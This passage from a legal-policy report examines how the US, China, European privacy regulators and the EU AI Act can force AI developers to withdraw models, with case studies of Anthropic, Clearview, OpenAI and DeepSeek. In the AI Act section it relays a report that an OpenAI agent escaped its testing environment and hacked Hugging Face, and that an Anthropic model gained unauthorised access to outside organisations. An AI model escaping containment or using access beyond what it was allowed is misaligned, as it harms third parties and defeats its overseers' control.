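The Commerce Department's own past advice is the main obstacle to its theory. In January 2009, in response to an inquiry about cloud computing, its Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that providing computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. In a second opinion in January 2011, the bureau concluded that cloud companies do not become "deemed exporters" by employing foreign IT staff (Nixon Peabody, 2011). The 2011 opinion is of limited help to Anthropic, because a cloud company's staff may come across customers' technology, while Anthropic's researchers work with the company's own.

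The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerned an online shop whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to a server in the United States, which processes it and returns the result. The bureau found "no export of software" in this arrangement, which is much like how someone abroad uses a chatbot. Mayer Brown writes that companies have relied widely on the bureau's three opinions, which were still on its website at the end of June 2026.

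The 2009 opinion is also relevant to why Anthropic had to turn off its models for everyone. The inquirer asked whether a cloud provider must determine its customers' nationality, and the bureau said it need not. Companies that followed this advice had little reason to build the identity checks that the department needed Anthropic to have in 2026.

However, each opinion addresses only the facts in one inquiry, and the bureau warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company that wrote to it then could not see what customers were running on its machines, whereas an AI developer supplies the program and screens the requests. In 2014 the bureau added that there "may be export of technology" even when no software is exported, so a control on dangerous answers might still be possible. It had also reminded the 2009 inquirer of a separate rule against knowingly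 helping with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons, which applies even to services that the rest of the regulations don't cover. If Anthropic learned that a customer was designing such a missile in a listed country, it would need a licence to keep serving that customer. But the rule applies only when a provider knows about the project, so it could not support cutting off hundreds of millions of users the provider knows nothing about.

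Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than their main conclusions suggest. When Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the letter was still secret and he was inferring its basis. He also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay came later, could draw on the published text, and finds the legal backing novel and uncertain. Both accept that export law covers the weights. A carefully drafted control on certain dangerous answers would have a respectable chance in court. The department instead ordered a ban on all foreign use, which would be much harder to defend.

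### The bill that would fill the gap

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted to give the department roughly the power it later claimed it already had. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities the department can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act. *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The commerce secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

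With this definition, the department would no longer have to argue about what counts as a release. A French engineer who uses a model on a server in Virginia is a foreign person reaching it from another place, whether she is in Boston or Lyon. The department would still have to show that the model is an item under the Act. It would also have to keep two congressional committees informed of any regulations it planned, but it would not need their approval.

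House members talked mostly about Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres because they are not allowed to buy them. Representative Bill Huizenga said, "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." But the definition covers any controlled item, and another supporter mentioned tools for offensive cyber operations.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the bill there in August. Republican Senator David McCormick and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden lead a companion bill.

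Opponents of the order to Anthropic can use this history. The House sponsor, Mike Lawler, told colleagues that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that favours tight controls on China, likewise says the bureau has no authority to require a licence when foreigners use controlled chips through the cloud. People campaigning for a bill have a reason to make the gap sound wide, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018. The Democrat who managed the debate, Gabe Amo, was more careful and said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. Still, the statements are awkward for the department because they come from people who want it to have more power.

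In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. The licence attaches to the chips, so the bureau avoided the riskier claim that renting computer time is an export. It could perhaps treat model weights in the same way, by licensing a copy for a foreign data centre on condition that the operator refuses certain customers.

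### Why Americans are harder to cut off

Even with the new Act, the department could regulate only foreign persons' access. An American in Ohio using an American model involves no export, so the government would need another legal power to stop it. Christakis examines the two obvious candidates.

The first is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. A model that an American company built and runs at home does not easily fit that description, unless officials present the threat as foreign exploitation of the model. The Act's Berman Amendment also exempts "informational materials" from controls, and Anthropic could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify.

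Emergency powers are more useful against particular foreign countries. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, so officials using sanctions have less trouble over whether a service counts as an export. The essay still considers emergency powers an even weaker basis than export law for the June order, mainly because of the Berman Amendment. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, which allowed the Commerce Department to act in an evening. A president would have a better case for cutting off users in one hostile country than users in Canada, and a much better case than for cutting off users in the United States.

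The Defense Production Act is an even poorer fit. It mainly lets the government require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government might use it to get Mythos 5 for its own agencies before anyone else. But the act is meant to get things made, so using it to take a product away from the public would reverse its purpose. Christakis cites legal commentary describing the act as an unstable basis even for compulsory testing of models.

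Congress could avoid the question of whether a model's answer has been exported by regulating the developer instead. A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. Such a law would regulate what an American company may do from its own offices, so the company would have to stop serving the model to users both in the United States and abroad.

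### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A lawsuit nearly tested the department's theory in court. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) explains that the company was well placed to complain because the order would have barred its developers in Canada from Fable 5 even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would gain ground that it could never recover. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that the company named Lutnick among the defendants.

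Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction to suspend it in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The export-control claim was the strongest, for the reasons given in the cloud opinions. The emergency-powers claim was difficult because the department had not relied on those powers, and export law has no Berman Amendment. The Administrative Procedure Act claim had to overcome section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review of agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had acted entirely outside its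 statutory authority.

No judge ruled on any of this, because the government lifted the order a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case once access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that the case was "never just about Legion" and that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. She was speaking for her client, but the dismissal did leave the department free to send another such letter on the same theory.

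Anthropic was not a party to the suit and, when asked about it, said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. The company was willing to sue the government, as it was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in two courts. But a developer that needs its product back quickly, and needs the same officials' goodwill for its next launch, will often do better by negotiating. An order can therefore stay in effect for as long as the government needs it, even if a court would eventually have found it unlawful.

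### China's draft rules

China, the home country of the leading open-weight developers, has proposed different limits in draft export controls that its commerce ministry published on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

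The draft controls would apply if a Chinese developer installed a restricted model in a São Paulo data centre to serve customers in Brazil, but not if those customers connected to servers in Shanghai. The ministry would therefore control the installation of a model abroad, which American lawyers find easiest to call an export, but not remote access, which the Commerce Department tried to control in June. If the final rules keep the exception for remote access, Beijing would need another law to make a Chinese developer cut off the foreign customers it serves from China.

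## Can a country enforce an order against a developer with no presence there?

A country can order a foreign AI developer to stop serving its residents, and fine it for refusing, even if the developer has no office, servers or money there. But the country will often be unable to collect the fine, so the developer's response depends mostly on whether refusing would harm it more than complying.

Data-protection regulators have dealt with this problem the longest, and their results have varied widely. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy within days of an order in 2023. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has resisted European regulators for years. The Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy in 2025 that European law did not apply to it, and its chatbot was still answering questions in Italian ten months later.

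### How European privacy law covers companies abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Article 3(2) extends it to companies outside the EU that handle personal data to offer goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or whose data handling relates to monitoring how people behave there. A chatbot developer with European users usually falls under the services rule because it handles their account details and conversations. The UK kept almost identical rules after leaving the EU.

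According to one of the regulation's recitals (explanatory passages), a company offers a service to people in the EU if it evidently intends to serve them, for instance by using a local language or currency. A website that people there can merely open is not enough. A developer that has never advertised in a country could therefore argue that it doesn't offer its service there.

Article 27 of the GDPR requires most companies that are subject to the regulation but have no establishment in the EU to appoint a representative there whom regulators can contact. But the representative may be a law firm that holds none of the company's money and cannot change its software. A company that denies the GDPR applies to it will also see no reason to appoint one.

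Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a regulator can fine a company and limit or ban its processing of personal data. A ban works much like a withdrawal order, because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user typed. But the ban protects only people in the regulator's territory, so the developer may keep running the same model for everyone else.

### Clearview AI in the British courts

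Clearview collects photographs of faces from the public internet and converts each one into a numerical code. A customer, typically a police force, uploads a picture and gets back similar faces with links to where they appeared. The database holds more than 30 billion photographs, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024).

In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice requiring it to stop obtaining and using UK residents' data and to delete what it held. Clearview appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal began by considering whether the Commissioner had jurisdiction.

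Clearview won at that stage, in October 2023, because its customers were foreign police and security agencies. The tribunal agreed that the company's work was related to its customers' monitoring of people in the UK, which satisfied Article 3. But the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law. As Slaughter and May explain, the tribunal placed the activities of foreign governments in that category and concluded that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction over Clearview.

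The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision on 6 October 2025. According to the tribunal's official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a company can monitor people without any human watching, by automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reports that the judges compared this to CCTV, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, whether or not anyone reviews the footage. Clearview's pictures also reveal behaviour, such as drinking, smoking or attending a sporting event. The judges added that the law covers a company whose processing is only related to someone else's monitoring.

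Clearview also argued from comity, the respect that courts show towards other states' laws and interests. It said that Britain would interfere with foreign states by regulating a contractor whose work "intersects" with their policing. The judges held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security. Clearview is a private company, as were some of its customers. On this reasoning, a developer cannot escape a user country's privacy law just by selling to foreign governments.

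The judges decided only that the Commissioner had the power to act. They sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the penalty was right. On 19 December 2025, before that could happen, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

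The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the issues from a written argument by Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. The issues are whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. The charity argues that Clearview must lose if the court finds that it monitors people itself, because Clearview claims no immunity for its own activities.

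No judgment had appeared by early December 2026, four and a half years after the fine, and British courts were still considering whether the regulator had the power to impose it. A government that feared imminent harm from an AI model could not wait that long.

### Leaving a market but keeping the database

Clearview has been willing to stop serving customers in a country, but not to give up its photographs of people there. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones opened a joint investigation into the company, which had a contract with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020. In February 2021 the commissioners recommended that it also stop collecting images of people in Canada and delete those it had. Later that year, Alberta's commissioner made these recommendations a binding order for that province.

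Clearview went to court, arguing that Alberta's law did not cover an American company that had not tried to sell its product in Canada since July 2020. The Alberta Court of Appeal rejected the argument on 4 December 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). The judges relied on the company's earlier sales in the province and on a business design that made collecting images of Albertans' faces unavoidable. Courts in Quebec and British Columbia also ruled against Clearview in 2026.

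The same design makes the order hard to obey. A photograph does not show where its subject lives, so Clearview would have to find and delete the right faces among billions, or give up the database. Anthropic had a similar sorting problem in June 2026, but it could later restore the models it had switched off. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview argued in the British case that a deletion order could end its business.

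Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have also fined Clearview. Biometric Update puts the total, including the British fine, at roughly €100 million. When France fined the company €20 million in 2022, chief executive Hoan Ton-That replied that EU privacy law did not apply to Clearview, because it had neither customers nor offices in France. France imposed a further fine in May 2023 after Clearview did not pay the first, according to Fortune (2024).

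When the Dutch authority imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in 2024, it treated Clearview's persistence after the other countries' sanctions as a sign that the violations were deliberate. It also issued four orders to end the violations, with up to €5.1 million in further penalties if Clearview did not comply. Clearview called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor. But it did not lodge an objection, and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Not objecting makes sense if Clearview does not intend to pay and thinks nobody can make it.

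CyberInsider reports that, apart from the case it contested, Clearview neither paid the fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data. The report follows a complaint by noyb, a Vienna privacy group campaigning against the company, but an August 2025 update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (Werner, 2024) also lists the Dutch fine as still unpaid.

The Dutch authority had power over people in the Netherlands, and it warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview would be illegal. Such a warning can keep a company out of a country's market, but it has little effect if the company sells only elsewhere, as Clearview said it did.

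Clearview negotiated a nationwide settlement at home when people in the United States sued over its use of their photographs. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that an appeals court later threw the settlement out, partly because its benefits were "meager". American courts can seize Clearview's property if it loses a case, so it had a reason to bargain that it did not have in the Netherlands.

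### Pursuing the managers

A company can avoid Europe more easily than its executives can. When the Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could fine the company's managers personally. In his view, directors are already liable if they know of violations, have the authority to stop them and consciously let them continue.

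In October 2025 noyb turned to criminal law, filing a complaint in Austria against Clearview AI that could expose the company's executives to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act, as CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, said that states run cross-border criminal procedures even for stolen bikes, according to PPC Land.

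A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate. Even if they brought charges and won, Austria would have to wait for an executive to enter the EU or persuade the United States to extradite one. Extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Unlike the French officer in the *Lotus* case, Clearview's managers can stay out of the EU, but the head of an AI company with European customers, staff and investors would find that much harder.

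### How ChatGPT left Italy and came back

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) sets out this chronology in its judgment in the later court case. OpenAI had no office in Italy and had founded its Irish subsidiary only six days before the ban.

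OpenAI itself stopped serving users in Italy and offered to cooperate, so Italian officials did not have to block anything. Later studies showed that some Italians got around OpenAI's block, but the company had done what the order required. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and set out the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month.

Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante had also told OpenAI to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, and later accused it of failing to do so. If the Garante was right, OpenAI made the changes it needed to reopen, then neglected an obligation once its access to users no longer depended on it.

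In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including its failure to run the campaign, its lack of a proper legal basis for training on personal data, and its failure to report the March 2023 breach. OpenAI challenged the fine in Rome, where the court suspended payment in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount from a bank or insurer. OpenAI did so, which gave Italy a way to collect if it won that the Netherlands did not have against Clearview.

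On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a main establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator about processing that affects several countries. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its main establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland at that point. The Garante had not said whether it would appeal when the Cross-Border Data Forum article appeared in March 2026.

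*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary from a French university research group on AI regulation, warns that this reasoning may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. The Garante had kept the violations it considered finished and sent only a continuing one to Ireland. If Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's Dublin office, it probably does not cover conduct that ended before the office opened.

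The court supported its view with a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of EU regulators, under which any pending case moves when a company sets up a main establishment. It also noted that other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland. But receiving a file does not give a regulator the power to impose a penalty, so the critics' main question is still open.

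The ruling would matter less for an urgent withdrawal order than for a fine. As the court acknowledged, Article 66 allows any affected national regulator to take provisional measures for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. Italy could therefore still order a chatbot offline for its residents in an emergency, even if the Irish regulator oversees the developer in all other matters.

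### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked about its use of personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European legislation did not apply to it. The Garante received the reply on 30 January and found it "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante Privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The same day, it restricted the processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect and opened an investigation.

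DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its website remained accessible there. The evidence comes from Italy's competition authority (AGCM, 2025), which was investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The authority's decision describes DeepSeek as having no establishment outside China and records that the web chat had been accessible from Italy since November 2023 and that the company voluntarily removed the app after 29 January 2025.

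Italians could still use DeepSeek's chatbot more than ten months after the Garante's order. On 10 December 2025, AGCM officials asked it in Italian how it was, to show that it was not simply a search engine, and it replied that it was well.

DeepSeek cooperated with this second authority. It hired a law firm's Milan office, according to its written commitments (DeepSeek, 2025), and attended a hearing. It promised to display permanent warnings in Italian, translate its terms of use in full and work on reducing hallucinations. The authority accepted the promises and closed the case without finding an infringement, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

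One of DeepSeek's promises was to show the Italian terms automatically to visitors with Italian IP addresses. It could therefore identify most users in Italy and block them, as OpenAI had done in 2023, but it gave them translated terms instead. The promise also undermines DeepSeek's reply to the Garante, because a website with special terms for Italian visitors is plainly meant for them.

Published accounts of DeepSeek's position in Italy conflict. Cross-Border Data Forum said that the Garante's ban was still in place in March 2026 and that the service was effectively excluded from the Italian market. The ban may well have continued, but the competition authority's evidence contradicts the claim that the service was excluded, at least for the website. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer-advice centre, writes that DeepSeek was allowed back after making commitments on data protection. It has probably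 confused DeepSeek with ChatGPT, which was allowed back after making such commitments in 2023.

DeepSeek has no EU establishment and therefore no lead regulator, so about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. If the Court of Rome is right, DeepSeek could open an office in Dublin and have the pending cases moved there. It would then face one principal regulator, but it would also have a company within reach of the Irish courts.

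### What made companies comply

The table sets out what each company stood to lose.

| Company and demand | What refusal put at risk | What compliance required | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop processing data of people in Italy (2023) | Italian users and its expansion in Europe | A few weeks offline, then changes to the product | Withdrew and negotiated its return |
| Clearview: stop serving Canadian customers (2020–21) | Sales in a country investigating it | Giving up those sales | Left during the investigation |
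| Clearview: delete residents' faces (Canada and Europe) | Fines that regulators struggled to collect | Possibly the whole database | Litigated or ignored the orders |
| DeepSeek: stop processing Italian users' data (2025) | Mainly the app's Italian users | Turning away Italian users or changing how it handles their data | Removed the app but kept the website |
| DeepSeek: warn Italians about errors (2025) | A finding of unfair commercial practice | Warnings, a translation and some technical work | Made binding commitments |

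Having assets in a country affects whether a developer pays a fine there more than whether it complies with an order. OpenAI complied with Italy's 2023 ban without an office in the country, and DeepSeek made commitments to Italy's competition authority without an office anywhere in Europe. Assets matter more when a company refuses to comply, because courts are generally reluctant to collect another country's fines. In August 2024 the Irish data-protection regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. No European regulator has obtained a similar result against Clearview.

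The prospect of future business is a better guide to whether a developer will comply, provided the country can take that business away. OpenAI had begun selling ChatGPT subscriptions two months before the Italian order and was setting up in Ireland. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened their own investigations that spring, so OpenAI might have lost much more than the Italian market by defying Italy. DeepSeek presumably wanted Italian users too, but it kept them through its website without the Garante's consent. Its chatbot was free, so Italy had no subscription payments to cut off. German regulators later turned to the app stores instead of relying on the company.

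The same company can obey one order and defy another because some orders are more burdensome than others. DeepSeek rebuffed the Garante but negotiated with Italy's competition authority, though it had no more presence in Italy in the second case. Adding a warning below a chat window takes very little effort. Clearview could leave Canada and keep its product, but deleting every Canadian face might have destroyed the product.

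There is much less evidence that personal liability or bad publicity changes what a company does. According to noyb, Clearview was still processing Europeans' data a year after Wolfsen threatened its managers. Its customers are police and other law-enforcement agencies, which may care more about finding suspects than about European privacy rulings. OpenAI sells to the general public and to cautious employers, so a reputation for ignoring regulators would probably hurt it more. But its fear of bad publicity is hard to separate from its fear of losing the European market.

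These are only three companies, and none of the regulators was trying to prevent a catastrophe. Still, a user country would have a fair chance of getting a large subscription business to withdraw a model from its residents, which is roughly what OpenAI did in Italy. A developer ordered to withdraw its main product worldwide would have far more to lose by obeying than by abandoning that one market. A developer that gives its model away and has no plans to open an office in the country might refuse even to withdraw the model there.

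## What can the European Union order under its AI Act?

The European Union can tell a developer anywhere in the world to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, and can fine a developer that refuses. A developer that complies must stop supplying the model in the 27 member states but can keep it running everywhere else. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By late November, press reports had described no enforcement steps other than requests for information.

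The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, expressly provides for withdrawing a model, and the Commission enforces the Act's rules on models for the whole Union through its AI Office. Italy, by contrast, had to use privacy law against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and a Rome court later held that Ireland's regulator should have handled OpenAI's case.

### Who the Act covers

The Act applies to "providers" (mainly developers) that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever those providers are established (Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products.

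*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines placing a model on the market as first making it available on the Union market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment. A company's free chatbot therefore counts, wherever its servers are.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission has no obvious power to stop a developer's own researchers from using an unreleased model kept in California. Article 2 covers foreign companies whose AI systems, such as chatbots built on a model, produce output used in the Union, but it has no matching rule for models.

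Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The models most likely to alarm a government are newer, so the later deadline doesn't apply to them.

A provider based outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it supplies a model there. Article 54, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative to check the provider's technical documents, keep copies for ten years and cooperate with the AI Office. Developers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Like a GDPR representative, the authorised representative need not hold any of the company's money. It must also resign, and tell the AI Office why, if it has reason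 to think the provider is breaking the Act. A developer that openly defies the Commission is therefore likely to lose its representative when the Commission most needs a contact in Europe.

### From questions to withdrawal

The Commission can begin by asking for documents and other information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

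*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also make the provider disable logs that would record what the evaluators did. But if the machines are in Virginia, the evaluators depend on the provider to let them in.

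Under Article 93, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, though a court would probably want comparable evidence before accepting that withdrawal was necessary.

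The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

### Does a "request" bind?

A "request" from the Commission under Article 93 is effectively an order, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

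The wording could still affect when a developer gets to court. Companies can normally ask the EU courts to annul only acts with binding legal effects. A developer could therefore challenge a withdrawal request at once if the judges considered it binding, but might have to wait for a fine if they considered the request only a step towards one. According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice can review all "decisions" that the Commission takes under the Act, but this does not settle whether a request is a decision.

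The implementing regulation is much clearer about emergencies. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission may "by decision, order interim measures", including keeping a model off the market. It may do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and it makes a prima facie (provisional) finding that the provider has broken the Act. This power is the closest European counterpart to the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

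A developer could plausibly argue that the emergency power is invalid. The Commission adopted the regulation under articles of the Act that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining procedures, and a power to ban a model at short notice is arguably neither. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to punish the original breach instead. The Commission cannot use the emergency power against a dangerous model whose provider has complied with the Act.

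### Withdrawing and recalling a served model

Article 93 applies the words "withdraw" and "recall" to models, but the Act defines them only for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing the supply of a system that is still in the supply chain. Recalling a system that deployers (the organisations using it) already have means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged.

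In a toaster withdrawal, shops take unsold toasters off their shelves. In a recall, the manufacturer takes back the ones people have already bought. Customers of a served model have nothing to send back, so the most sensible reading is that withdrawal stops the developer from taking new EU customers, while recall cuts off existing ones. For a recall, the developer would close those customers' accounts and cancel the keys that let their software connect to the model, and its cloud partners would do the same for their own customers.

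But a developer arguably supplies a served model again each time the model answers a question. If so, withdrawal alone would end all use in the Union. The Commission could avoid this dispute by requesting both withdrawal and recall.

The Act defines making a model available as supplying it on the Union market, so a developer complies with a withdrawal request once it stops supplying people and companies in the EU. Customers in Brazil can keep using the model, probably even if a data centre in Frankfurt processes their requests, since the developer is not supplying them on the Union market. The definition of recall includes disabling a model's use and does not mention the Union, so an official might argue that a recall must disable the model everywhere. That reading would be strained, because the Act's rules for models apply only to providers that supply them in the Union.

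Withdrawing a model from the European market could leave in place the danger that prompted the withdrawal, because an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, can attack a European hospital over the internet from American servers whether or not its developer sells the model in Europe. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

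### If an American developer ignores the request

Suppose an American company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion runs its model only on US servers. It sells subscriptions in Europe and has a bank account in Dublin and a law firm in Brussels as its representative. The Commission requests that it withdraw the model, and the company keeps selling. The largest possible fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million.

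| Step | Who acts | Assets within reach | The company's recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to withdraw | The Commission | None | Object beforehand; perhaps ask the EU courts to annul the request |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission | None yet | Reply in writing, with at least 21 days to do so, and see the file |
| Fine of up to €600 million | The Commission | None until someone collects it | Appeal to the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine |
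| Collection in Europe | National authorities, at the Commission's request | The Dublin account, debts owed by European customers, shares in any EU subsidiary | Ask the EU courts, or in some cases a national court, to suspend collection |
| Collection in the United States | The Commission, through an American court | The headquarters, the servers and the main bank accounts | Argue that American courts do not collect foreign penalties |

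Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market-surveillance regulation. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent. The EU treaties give a provider two months to sue after the Commission imposes a fine. Suing does not suspend the fine unless the court orders it.

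Collecting the fine is the weakest step. The company could empty its Dublin account while the case was under way, and the Commission would then have to look for money that customers still owed the company or ask an American court to enforce the fine, which it might refuse to do. But the Commission has five years to collect after the fine becomes final, and each attempt to enforce payment restarts that period. The company would have to keep its money out of Europe the whole time, which would be awkward if it hoped to expand there.

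The Commission also has no clear power to impose a fine that grows each day a company disobeys. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which would normally work this way, but does not give the Commission the power to impose one. If the company paid its €600 million fine and kept disobeying, the Commission would probably have to start a new case.

None of these steps would switch off the model. The Commission also could not simply send the same request to a reseller because, according to the law firm Freshfields, the Act has importer and distributor roles for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. The Commission has some direct authority over chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices for systems whose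 provider also supplies the underlying model. But any order under those rules would go to the same American company.

### How likely is a withdrawal?

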